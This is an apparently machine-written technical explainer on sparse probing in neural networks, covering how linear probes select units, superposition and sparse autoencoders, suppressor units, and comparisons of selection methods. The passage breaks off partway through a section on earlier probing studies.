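# Sparse probing: finding which units of a neural network carry information about a concept

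## What a probe is and which units it reads

Sparse probing finds where a neural network holds information about a chosen concept, such as "this text is French" or "this word is a verb". A researcher runs labelled examples through the network, records the numbers it computes on the way to its output, and trains a small classifier (the probe) to predict the labels from those numbers. The probe is sparse because the researcher limits how many of the numbers it can use, sometimes to one. The numbers it uses are candidates for where the network holds the concept. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) probed for over 100 concepts in seven language models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters.

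These numbers are only candidates, because a number can predict very well whether text is French and still have no effect on how the network processes French text.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network computes in layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are called its activations.

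Most networks in the probing literature are now transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each token separately and hold about two thirds of the parameters in the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied.

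Leaving attention aside, an MLP layer changes the residual stream $h$ of a token like this:

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{in}}\,\gamma(h^{(\ell-1)}) + b_{\text{in}}\right) + b_{\text{out}}$$

The innermost function, $\gamma$, rescales the stream to a standard size, and $W_{\text{in}}$ turns it into a longer list. The function $\sigma$ then acts on each entry separately. The simplest version, ReLU, sets negative entries to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the list back to the same number of entries as the stream, and the layer adds the result to the stream.

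### What counts as a unit

A unit is one coordinate of a layer's activations. In a transformer's MLP layer, the natural units are the entries of the hidden vector just after the nonlinearity $\sigma$, which are called neurons. In Gurnee and colleagues' study, the smallest model has 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons across all its layers, and the largest has about 524,000 neurons.

Convolutional networks work on grids such as images or game boards. A convolutional layer applies each of its small filters at every position of the grid, producing one number per position. The resulting grid of numbers, called a channel, counts as a single unit even though it has many values for one input. A probe can read the channel's value at one position or a summary of its values across all positions.

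The remaining kind of unit comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. An encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer vector $z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}})$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1,$$

where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt vector and the penalty $\lambda\|z\|_1$ pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Each entry of $z$ is an SAE feature. The original network computes with its neurons and channels directly, whereas SAE features exist only in the second network. They are also an approximation: Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, count the leftover reconstruction error, which nobody can readily interpret, among the drawbacks of working with them.

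### Training a probe for French

A linear probe for a yes-or-no concept is a weighted sum of activations, squashed into a probability:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top a + b)}}$$

Here $a$ is the vector of activations, $w$ holds one weight per unit, and $b$ is a constant. Fitting $w$ and $b$ is ordinary logistic regression.

To probe for "this text is French", Gurnee and colleagues took passages from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament documents in many languages, and labelled each passage by its language. They ran the passages through a model and recorded the activations of the neurons in one layer. A neuron has one activation per token, so they averaged each neuron's activations over the passage to get one vector $a$ per passage. They then fitted $w$ and $b$ to make $\hat p$ high for the French passages and low for the others, and scored the probe on passages not used in the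 fit. Without this held-out test, a good score might only mean that the probe had memorised its examples.

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced this kind of probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Training the probe doesn't change the network's weights, because no training signal flows back into them. The fitting problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. The probe measures only how well a flat boundary in activation space separates the classes. It is deliberately simple because a more powerful classifier might compute the concept from simpler information in the activations, and its success would then reflect the classifier more than the network.

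A dense probe can give weight to every unit in the layer, while a $k$-sparse probe has at most $k$ non-zero weights. With $k=1$, the probe amounts to a threshold on one unit. Choosing the $k$ units from thousands is a separate search problem.

The choice of examples matters about as much as the choice of classifier. Gurnee and colleagues give the case of a probe for politicians' names. If every counterexample is a random token, a unit that responds to any person's name will look like a politician unit. If every example is a person's name, the probe cannot tell a unit for politicians from a unit for politics in general. Averaging over a passage has a similar cost, because a unit that responds only to French nouns also has a high average on French text. (For their French neuron they went back and recorded its activation on every token, which deals with this worry.)

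### Scoring the probe

Suppose the held-out set has 1,000 texts, 100 of them French, and the probe does as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Probe predicts French | Probe predicts not French |
|---|---|---|
| **French text** | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| **Other text** | 30 false positives | 870 true negatives |

Accuracy is 96%, which sounds better than it is, since a probe that never predicted French would get 90%. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are right, 90/120 = 0.75. Recall is the share of French texts that the probe catches, 90/100 = 0.90. F1 is their harmonic mean,

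$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.90}{0.75 + 0.90} \approx 0.82,$$

and it is low whenever either of them is low. Gurnee and colleagues use F1 as their main score because they care more about the positive class.

All of these depend on the probe's threshold between yes and no, but AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn French text gets a higher score than a randomly drawn non-French text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. AUC also doesn't depend on how rare the concept is, which can make a probe look better than it is. If only 10 of the 1,000 texts were French and the error rates stayed the same, AUC would not change, but precision would drop to about 0.21.

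The balance between precision and recall can also indicate what a unit responds to. A neuron that responds to all Romance languages would have high recall but low precision as a French detector. If the probe read single tokens, a neuron that responds only to French nouns would have high precision but low recall.

### Why a single unit can mean anything

Individual coordinates may not correspond to anything meaningful. A vector can be written in infinitely many coordinate systems, and the network might spread each concept across all the coordinates.

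The usual argument that neurons differ from other directions in activation space is that the function $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns the pair of activations $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes $(\sqrt2, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. The layer therefore computes something different in rotated coordinates. Axes that the architecture distinguishes in this way are called a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes it more likely that each neuron means something by itself, but doesn't guarantee it.

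The residual stream of a transformer has no such operation. Every layer reads it and writes to it through a full matrix, so one can rotate the stream and build the opposite rotation into the matrices. According to *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisation methods, this leaves the function exactly unchanged provided that the same rotation applies to the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix, and that rotation does not affect the normaliser, as is the case with RMSNorm. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied a random rotation to all the matrices of a trained model, and the loss changed by much less than it does between random seeds.

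The architecture gives no residual coordinate a special role, but in trained models the coordinates are not quite interchangeable. In the same study, a typical layer had 20 to 60 residual coordinates, out of 1,280, that reached extreme values, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam, the standard optimiser, because it rescales the update to each weight separately and so treats the stored axes as special. A follow-up posted on LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained a 12-million-parameter model with plain gradient descent instead and found no privileged basis. Still, extreme values in a coordinate are a poor reason to expect it to represent a concept such as French.

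*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports a direct test on small convolutional image classifiers. The researchers applied a random rotation to the representation and then retrained. Retraining could not undo the rotation, and accuracy fell significantly. Convolutional networks with residual connections often also apply a ReLU after each addition to the stream, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that this rules out arbitrary mixing of channels even in the stream. In the 2023 experiments, networks trained from different starting points did not develop matching neurons, so a finding about a particular neuron applies only to the network it came from.

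### Units that respond to several concepts

Even when the axes are special, a single neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. In the 70-million-parameter model, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that looked like an almost perfect detector for the phrase "prime factors", but on a wider sample of text it also responded to "International Coven" and many other unrelated phrases.

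One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A toy case with two neurons and three concepts:

- Neuron 1 is active on French text and on chess commentary.
- Neuron 2 is active on legal text and on chess commentary.

Neither neuron identifies a concept alone, but a probe that reads both can pick out French, legal text or chess when only one of them is present. A French legal text activates both neurons, so the probe can't distinguish it from chess. This interference comes from packing several concepts into the same neurons, and there is less of it when the concepts rarely occur together.

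Superposition implies polysemantic units, but the inference does not run safely the other way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose although there were enough neurons to go round. (Their definition of "polysemantic" is also stricter than the common one: intervening on the neuron must affect behaviour tied to both concepts.)

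Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a response to this problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham and colleagues motivate them by noting that some neurons are polysemantic and that concepts in the residual stream have no reason to line up with its coordinates. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. An SAE gives the probe a new set of axes to choose from, which may or may not match the concept under study better than the original axes.

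### Present, readable, used

Information about a concept is present in a unit if the unit's activations are distributed differently when the concept is there than when it is absent. It is readable by a given type of probe if a probe of that type can recover it on held-out examples. The network uses the information if its output depends on it, so that changing the activation changes the output. People often confuse these properties, but in practice a unit can contain information that a probe cannot read or that the network does not use.

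A neuron might have an activation near 0 on French text and either +1 or −1 on all other text. Its activation would be enough to identify French text, but a linear probe that reads only this neuron could not separate French from the rest, because it sets a single threshold and the French activations lie between the other two values. For this reason, Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from a low probe score that a network does not encode a property.

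A bigger problem is that a probe can read information from a network that the network doesn't use. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) attributes this to the set-up, because the network and the probe are trained separately and the probe's score never involves the network's own output. He describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, who built training data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property was useless for the network's task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the network's activations. Probes can recover a good deal of information even from networks with random weights, because activations are a function of the input, and many functions preserve some information about their input even when they serve no purpose.

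Showing that a network uses the information in a unit requires an intervention, because a probe score cannot provide that evidence. In ablation, researchers replace a unit's activation with zero, its average or its value on another input, and measure how the output changes. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the French neuron of their smallest model at zero, the model's prediction loss on French text rose by 8% on average, while other languages were nearly unaffected.

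A circuit is a set of units and the connections between them that together carry out a particular computation. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) broadly distinguishes methods by purpose: probing is used to test whether the network encodes a property, interventions to test whether a component causes a behaviour, and circuit analysis to find the algorithm the network uses to get from input to output.

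Circuits also give some evidence on whether neurons are the right units to read. Arora and colleagues looked for the units behind subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, and tested each candidate set by replacing everything outside it with average values. Circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the outputs of the same MLP layers, which are one matrix multiplication later. They hypothesize that this is because neurons have a privileged basis, which the outputs lack.

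## How a sparse probe chooses its units

Training a $k$-sparse probe means deciding which $k$ units it reads and what weight each of them gets. As a single problem, this is

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\!\left(1+e^{-z_i(w^\top a_i+b)}\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|w\|_0\le k.$$

$a_i$ is the activation vector of example $i$, the label $z_i$ is $+1$ if the concept is present and $-1$ if absent, and $\|w\|_0$ is the number of non-zero weights. The sum is the logistic loss, which is small when the probe gives the correct labels high probability. Nearly all the difficulty is in choosing the units, because the weights are easy to find once the units are fixed.

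The obvious approach is to fit a probe on every possible set of $k$ units and keep the best. For $k=1$ in a layer of 10,000 units that takes 10,000 small fits, which is practical. For $k=5$ the number of sets is

$$\binom{10{,}000}{5}=\frac{10{,}000\times 9{,}999\times 9{,}998\times 9{,}997\times 9{,}996}{120}\approx 8.3\times10^{17},$$

and at a million fits per second the search would take about 26,000 years. The problem is also NP-hard, as Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017) note in *Sparse Classification*, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. Practical methods either settle for a cheap score or search in a way that rules out most sets without fitting them.

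Gurnee and colleagues describe six methods for choosing the units. After applying each method, they fit a new logistic probe on the chosen units, so differences in the final score come from the choice of units and not from the type of classifier.

### Scoring each unit separately

The simplest methods give every unit a score of its own and keep the $k$ highest. The mean-difference score of unit $j$ is

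$$s_j=\left|\bar a_j^{+}-\bar a_j^{-}\right|,$$

the gap between its average activation with and without the concept. A neuron that averages 0.9 on French passages and 0.1 on other passages scores 0.8. Computing this for a whole layer takes one pass through the data.

The mean difference depends on a unit's scale. Suppose one neuron has a mean difference of 2 and a standard deviation of 10 within each class, while another has a mean difference of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The second separates the classes far better, but the first scores higher. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which applies this kind of selection to SAE features and similar units, first divides each unit's activations by their average non-zero size.

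The F-statistic handles scale more directly, because it compares the variation between classes with the variation inside them. For two classes with $N_+$ and $N_-$ examples, it is

$$F_j=\frac{N_+N_-}{N_++N_-}\cdot\frac{(\bar a_j^{+}-\bar a_j^{-})^2}{v_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the unit's variance within the classes. In the example above, the second neuron's gap is 2 standard deviations and the first neuron's is only 0.2, so the F-statistic ranks them the right way round.

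Mutual information is more general. It measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the label, whatever the shape of the relationship:

$$I_j=\sum_{z}\int p(a_j,z)\,\log\frac{p(a_j,z)}{p(a_j)\,p(z)}\,da_j.$$

The densities in this formula are unknown. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, call continuous variables the hardest case to estimate, and neuron activations are continuous. Gurnee and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour approximation. The formula's generality is also only partly useful here, because some units that score highly are ones a linear probe cannot use, such as the neuron that is near 0 on French text and at $\pm1$ elsewhere.

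Choosing among thousands of units can itself cause overfitting. Suppose 10,000 units are all independent noise and the training set has 100 French passages and 100 others. The largest mean difference between the two groups would be more than half a standard deviation by chance. A threshold on that unit would classify about 61% of the training passages correctly, but only 50% of new ones. Selection therefore has to use only the training examples, as it does in *Beyond SAEs*, leaving the held-out examples for scoring.

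### Scoring units together

The remaining methods take into account the information that other units already provide. One method trains a dense probe with an $L_1$ penalty, which adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$ to the loss and pushes many weights to exactly zero. Each unit's score is the absolute value of its weight.

Bertsimas and colleagues consider the $L_1$ penalty good for narrowing down a large pool of variables but poor for the final selection. They tested it on artificial data for which they knew the relevant variables. With enough examples, the $L_1$ method found all of them, but it also kept irrelevant ones, even when given more data. On gene data from 1,145 lung cancer patients, it used 171 of 14,858 genes to tell two tumour types apart, with an AUC of 0.987, while their exact method used 50, with an AUC of 0.982. Nobody knows which genes are the correct ones, so this result shows only that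 the exact method needed fewer variables.

There is a further problem with cutting an $L_1$ probe down to $k$ units. Its weights suit a probe that reads many units at once, and a unit that ranks high in that company may do less well when most of the others are gone. Adaptive thresholding reduces this problem by shrinking the set in stages:

1. Train a probe on a large set of units, with a mixture of $L_1$ and $L_2$ penalties (the $L_2$ penalty is on the squared size of the weights).
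2. Keep the units with the largest absolute weights and drop the rest.
3. Retrain on the units that remain, so that the weights adjust to the smaller set.
4. Repeat on a schedule until the desired $k$.

A single run of the method gives a probe at every size along the way. Gurnee and colleagues used it to go from $k=256$ down to $k=1$. The method is still greedy, because a unit dropped early cannot return even if it would have been useful in a smaller set.

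### Optimal search with cutting planes

Optimal sparse probing searches directly for the best set of units. It uses an algorithm by Bertsimas and colleagues that can prove a set is optimal without fitting a probe to every other possible set. Bertsimas also co-wrote the sparse probing paper.

Let $s$ be a list of zeros and ones marking the units that the probe may read. Let $c(s)$ be the lowest loss the probe can reach using those units, including a penalty $\|w\|_2^2/(2\gamma)$ on large weights. Computing $c(s)$ for one set only requires fitting the probe on those units. Bertsimas and colleagues proved that $c$ is convex if the entries of $s$ may also take values between 0 and 1. A tangent plane to a convex function lies on or below it everywhere, so the plane at one set gives a lower bound on the loss of every other set.

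The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with a guess, such as the units from an $L_1$ probe. Fit a probe on them to get $c(s)$ and its slope.
2. Add the tangent plane at that point to a list.
3. Find the set of at most $k$ units for which the highest plane in the list is lowest. That height is a lower bound on the loss of any permitted set.
4. Fit a probe on this new set and add its tangent plane.
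5. Stop when the lowest loss found so far equals the lower bound, since no other set can then do better.

The planes carry information about units that the current probe does not read. The slope in the direction of unit $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial s_j}=-\frac{\gamma}{2}\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i a_{ij}\Big)^2,$$

where the fit supplies one coefficient $\alpha_i$ per example. Gurnee and colleagues used the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-z_i(w^\top a_i+b))$, which is zero for any example that lies on the correct side of the boundary by a sufficient margin. For those examples $\alpha_i$ is zero too. The slope is therefore steep for units whose activations line up with the examples that the current probe gets wrong or only just gets right.

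The algorithm always finishes eventually, but it can take a long time. Bertsimas and colleagues tested it on artificial data with 1,000 variables, 30 of them relevant. It needed thousands of planes and hit a three-minute limit when there were few examples, but took only a few seconds and fewer than twenty planes when there were many. It usually found the optimal set early and spent most of its time proving it was optimal. So a run that hits its time limit may well have found the right answer, but this isn't guaranteed.

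### How the methods compare

Gurnee and colleagues ran five of the six methods on their language models for $k=1$ to $8$, leaving out adaptive thresholding. For each combination of model and concept, they took the held-out F1 from the best layer, then averaged these scores. To save time, they first kept only the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences in each layer. For optimal sparse probing, they kept only the top 50 and stopped the solver after 60 seconds.

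| Selection method | F1 at $k=1$ | F1 at $k=3$ | F1 at $k=8$ | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random units | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.26 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.30 |
| $L_1$ weights | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

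The methods differ very little in F1. Mean difference scores 0.012 lower than optimal sparse probing at $k=8$ and is about 180 times faster. The gap in speed would be larger still if both had searched the same pool of neurons. Guyon and Elisseeff offer a general reason why simple rankings perform well. Such rankings are biased, but they vary less from sample to sample than methods that search over combinations.

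Joint methods tend to do slightly better at larger $k$. Mean difference and the F-statistic are narrowly best at $k=1$, optimal sparse probing is best from $k=2$ to $k=5$, and $L_1$ weights are best from $k=6$. We would expect this if scoring units separately sometimes selects later units that repeat information from earlier ones. But the differences are small and averaged over many tasks, so they are weak evidence for that explanation.

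The "optimal" method can score lower than other methods because it minimises a penalised hinge loss on the training examples, whereas the table shows F1 on held-out examples after a logistic refit. Gurnee and colleagues also report that the solver often reached its time limit, particularly for larger $k$, and that the $L_2$ penalty often had to be fairly high for the solver to converge quickly.

In the random row, eight arbitrary neurons reach a surprisingly high F1 of 0.755, which Gurnee and colleagues take to mean that even random neurons contain substantial information about the concept. Two features of the set-up probably raise this score. By their description, the filter to 1,024 neurons applied to all the experiments, so the random neurons came from a promising pool. That pool is half of each layer in their smallest model and one sixteenth in the largest. Choosing the layer that scores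 best on held-out data also favours lucky draws. Whatever the reason for the high score, F1 for a chosen set is hard to interpret without F1 for random units to compare it with.

The filter also limits what "provably optimal" can mean. When the solver finishes, it has proved only that no other set of $k$ units from the 50 it received has a lower training loss at that level of penalty. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose 5 units from 50, which is roughly one in 400 billion of the possible 5-unit sets in a layer of 10,000. This matters because the best set sometimes includes units with a small mean difference, which the filter can remove.

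Gurnee and colleagues recommend mean difference when speed matters most, adaptive thresholding for a sweep over many values of $k$, and optimal sparse probing when a formal guarantee is needed. They also suggest combining the methods, using fast scores to find promising neurons and layers and then the optimal method to improve and check the result.

### Four channels

A small artificial example shows how selection can go wrong even with unlimited data. The label $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $n$ and $m$ are independent standard normal noise. There are four channels:

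- $A = z + n$
- $B = n$
- $C = z + m$
- $D = C$, an exact copy

A probe that uses only channel $A$ predicts $z$ from the sign of $A$. When $z=+1$, the prediction is right if $n>-1$, which has probability $\Phi(1)=0.841$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The case $z=-1$ is symmetric. $C$ and $D$ have the same distribution as $A$, so each also gives 84.1% accuracy. $B$ is independent of the label, so it gives 50%.

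There are six possible pairs:

| Pair | Best combination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $\{C,D\}$ | $C$ | 84.1% |
| $\{B,C\}$ or $\{B,D\}$ | $C$ | 84.1% |
| $\{A,C\}$ or $\{A,D\}$ | $A+C=2z+n+m$ | 92.1% |
| $\{A,B\}$ | $A-B=z$ | 100% |

Adding $D$ to $C$ doesn't help, because any weighted sum of the two is a multiple of $C$. Adding $C$ to $A$ raises the accuracy to $\Phi(2/\sqrt2)=\Phi(\sqrt2)=0.921$, because the label's contribution doubles while the noise $n+m$ has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt2$. Guyon and Elisseeff use the same pair of cases to show that two variables that look redundant can still be better together, as long as their noise is independent. With $A$ and $B$, subtraction removes the noise completely.

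The mean differences are 2 for $A$, $C$ and $D$, and 0 for $B$. A filter that keeps the top three channels discards $B$, which belongs to the best pair. An optimal search among the remaining three would return $\{A,C\}$ or $\{A,D\}$, with 92.1% accuracy instead of 100%, and a valid proof that no other pair among those three does better. Switching to the F-statistic or mutual information wouldn't help, because $B$ is independent of the label and no score computed from $B$ alone can distinguish it from pure noise.

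Ranking by mean difference can do worse than this. In a finite sample, the scores of $A$ and $C$ differ slightly by chance, while $C$ and $D$ always tie. Half the time, $C$ scores higher than $A$, so the top two channels are $C$ and $D$, and $D$ adds no information beyond $C$.

A joint method can find $\{A,B\}$ if $B$ is still in the pool. For example, a dense probe with a light $L_1$ penalty and enough examples would put nearly all its weight on $A$ and $B$, with opposite signs. A heavy $L_2$ penalty makes a joint method less likely to choose this pair, because it keeps the weights close to zero, where each unit lowers the loss roughly in proportion to its weight times its mean difference. If the penalty is strong enough, the "optimal" pair is one with the largest mean differences, and $B$ is left out even without a filter. Raising the penalty to make the solver faster therefore risks missing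 units like $B$.

### A selected unit may know nothing about the concept

$B$ is a suppressor unit, one that says nothing about the concept alone but improves a probe by cancelling noise in another unit. In the best probe its weight is as large as $A$'s. A researcher who took the selected units as a list of places where the network holds $z$ would be wrong about half the list. (Whether the network itself performs the subtraction is a different question.)

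Neuroscientists had the same problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with the same structure as $A$ and $B$. One sensor measures a brain signal plus interference, such as a heartbeat, and a second sensor measures only the interference. The best classifier subtracts the second measurement from the first, so both sensors get weights of equal size. A surgeon who used those weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

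A suppressor can even have the larger weight. In another of their examples, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, and the second has a correlation of 0.04, which differs from zero only because of sampling noise. The noise in the two channels is correlated, and the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label.

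Haufe and colleagues then ran a simulation with 64 channels in an 8-by-8 grid. The signal was in the two left corners and a stronger distractor was in the two upper corners, so they overlapped at the upper left. They trained logistic classifiers on 100 simulated datasets and compared the weights with the true pattern of the signal. The correlation was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with an $L_1$ penalty and 0.76 with an $L_2$ penalty. All the classifiers put large weights on the upper right corner, where there was no signal.

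Those misplaced weights were also highly stable across datasets, so they would have passed a significance test. The $L_1$ penalty, which makes a classifier sparse, did not remove them. Haufe and colleagues argue that sparse weights do not generally imply that the signal is confined to a few channels.

Their correction is to ask how each channel varies with the classifier's output instead of how much weight it has:

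$$\text{pattern}_j\ \propto\ \operatorname{Cov}\!\left(a_j,\ w^\top a\right).$$

In the simulation, patterns calculated this way from the same classifiers had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true patterns. The probe that reads $A-B$ outputs exactly $z$. The covariance with $z$ is 1 for $A$ and 0 for $B$, so the correction identifies $B$ as the suppressor. The covariance is also 1 for channels $C$ and $D$, which the probe never reads.

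If the true label replaces the classifier's output, this covariance is half the mean difference (for balanced classes with labels $\pm1$), so the simplest selection score can also be used to check the results of more sophisticated ones. With enough data, ranking by mean difference never places a suppressor above an informative unit, but it misses the accuracy that a suppressor can add. Joint selection can gain that accuracy, but the researcher then has to check each selected unit's own mean difference before concluding that the network represents the concept there.

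The check has limits. A unit can vary with French because it responds to something that tends to accompany French in the dataset, and Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns also highlight channels belonging to correlated processes. A unit with zero covariance can also still carry information about French. The neuron that is near 0 on French and at $\pm1$ elsewhere has the same mean in both cases, but it is not a suppressor.

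### An informative unit may be missing

The best pair also leaves out $C$ and $D$. Each predicts the label with 84.1% accuracy, but neither can improve a probe that already has $A$ and $B$. So a unit's absence from a sparse probe is not evidence that the unit lacks the information. Guyon and Elisseeff note more generally that a set of variables that is useful for prediction may exclude many that are relevant but redundant.

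Gurnee and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of sparse probing, since a probe that uses as few neurons as possible may miss important ones that are redundant in the dataset. Their remedy is iterative pruning, where the researcher runs the selection, removes the chosen units, and repeats the selection on the rest. In the four-channel example with $k=2$, the first round gives $\{A,B\}$ at 100% and the second gives $\{C,D\}$ at 84.1%. With $k=1$, the first three rounds give $A$, $C$ and $D$ in some order, all at 84.1%, and the fourth gives $B$ at 50%. Pruning one unit at a time is slower but keeps suppressors separate from informative units.

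The procedure needs a stopping rule. Waiting for the score to fall to chance may mean removing most of the layer, given how well random neurons did in the comparison above. It is more sensible to stop when the newly selected units do no better than the same number of random ones. Pruning can also break up useful combinations. If the first round picks $\{A,C\}$, the unit that $B$ is useful with is gone, so later rounds cannot detect the information $B$ carries in that combination.

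Another remedy is to repeat the selection on resampled data, which Guyon and Elisseeff recommend for anyone who wants a stable solution. The researcher draws many new training sets from the original examples, typically with replacement, runs the selection on each, and counts how often each unit is selected. If two neurons carry nearly the same information, a single run with $k=1$ selects only one of them, but over a hundred runs each may be selected many times. A unit that is selected in almost every run has no close substitute in the layer.

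Resampling doesn't reveal exact copies. $C$ and $D$ tie in every resample, so a program that breaks ties by position would always return $C$ and never $D$. Checking for units that correlate strongly with a selected one catches such cases. Resampling doesn't expose suppressors either, since a search that can find $\{A,B\}$ will keep finding it. How often a unit is selected across resamples doesn't show whether it carries the concept, and copies and suppressors need separate checks.

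### Reading accuracy against k

Researchers usually train probes at several values of $k$ and plot the score against $k$. The shape of the curve depends on the selection method as well as on the activations. For the four channels, the accuracies are:

| Selection | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best set of each size | 84.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Best set after a filter removes $B$ | 84.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% | – |
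| Mean-difference ranking | 84.1% | 84.1% or 92.1% | 92.1% | 100% |

Someone who saw only the last row might conclude that an accurate probe needs all four channels, when it needs two.

These figures assume unlimited data. A larger $k$ never worsens the best possible loss on the training set, because the probe can give the extra units zero weight, but it can worsen the loss on held-out data. Bertsimas and colleagues describe held-out performance as an inverted U, in which too few variables miss part of the signal and too many let the classifier fit noise, and they choose the $k$ at the peak. On their artificial data, the exact method peaked close to the true number of variables, while $L_1$ selection peaked at a much larger $k$.

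A curve that starts high and stays flat means that one unit predicts the concept about as well as many do. A curve that starts low and jumps after a few units is harder to interpret. It might reflect superposition, with several polysemantic neurons that identify the concept only together. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the concept could also be a union of narrower ones. "Athlete", for instance, might correspond to separate neurons for different sports. Or the concept could be an intersection. A probe for living female soccer players might need one neuron for "living", one for "female" and one for "plays soccer", and would do badly with any one alone. They suggest checking for a union by seeing whether only one of the neurons is active for each athlete, but this test does not work for an intersection. A suppressor can also cause the jump, as it does from 84.1% to 100% in the four-channel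 example.

If a probe's performance improves slowly as hundreds of units are added, this suggests that no small set of units holds the concept in a form that a linear probe can use. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for false statements, sparse probes did poorly, and performance kept improving until about $k=1{,}024$, where accuracy reached 90% in the best layer. They think the probe detected a pattern of confusion at an unexpected ending rather than a representation of falsehood.

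Probes on randomly chosen units also improve as $k$ grows. In the comparison of methods, going from one unit to eight raised F1 by 0.058 for mean difference and by 0.182 for random selection. A rise in F1 is therefore weak evidence that the added units are specifically related to the concept. The gap between the two methods is more informative, and it shrank from 0.259 to 0.135.

F1 can also level off while the probe is still improving, since it depends only on which side of the threshold each example falls. For compound words such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues plotted the logistic loss instead. The loss fell steadily as $k$ grew, then flattened at a fairly sharp bend. They consider it plausible that the bend indicates how many neurons the model uses for the concept. But a flat curve only shows that more units do not improve the prediction. With the best sets of channels, the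 curve is flat from $k=2$, even though $C$ and $D$ both carry the label.

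## What held-out prediction shows about single neurons

Several years before Gurnee and colleagues probed language models, other researchers counted how many units it takes to predict a concept on new examples. They used different networks and selection methods, but all found that the number varies widely between concepts.

### Earlier counts of units

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, studied recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were common in translation before transformers. They trained a linear probe to predict each word's part of speech from a translation network's activations, and ranked the units by the size of their weights. With every unit available, the probe tagged 93.5% of held-out English words correctly. It reached 89.1% when retrained on only the top tenth of the units, and 80.6% when retrained on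 only the bottom tenth. So the ranking finds better units, but even the lowest-ranked ones carry a lot of information. All three figures are less impressive when compared with a baseline that ignores the network and gives each word its most frequent tag, which is right 91.6% of the time.

To compare concepts, Dalvi and colleagues counted how many of the top units it took to make up a quarter of the probe's weight. The count was a couple of units for month names and several dozen for nouns and verbs. The ten words that most activated one unit were nine month names and "presidential".

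Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, chose units greedily, adding at each step the one that most improved prediction on validation data. They probed the final layer of BERT, an early transformer, which has 768 units. Picking 50 of them this way takes more than 37,000 fits per concept if every candidate set needs its own probe. They avoided this by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the activations for each value $v$ of a grammatical property, such as past or present tense. For any set of units $S$, the probe is then

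$$p(v\mid a_S)\ \propto\ p(v)\;\mathcal N\!\left(a_S;\ \mu_{v,S},\ \Sigma_{v,S}\right),$$

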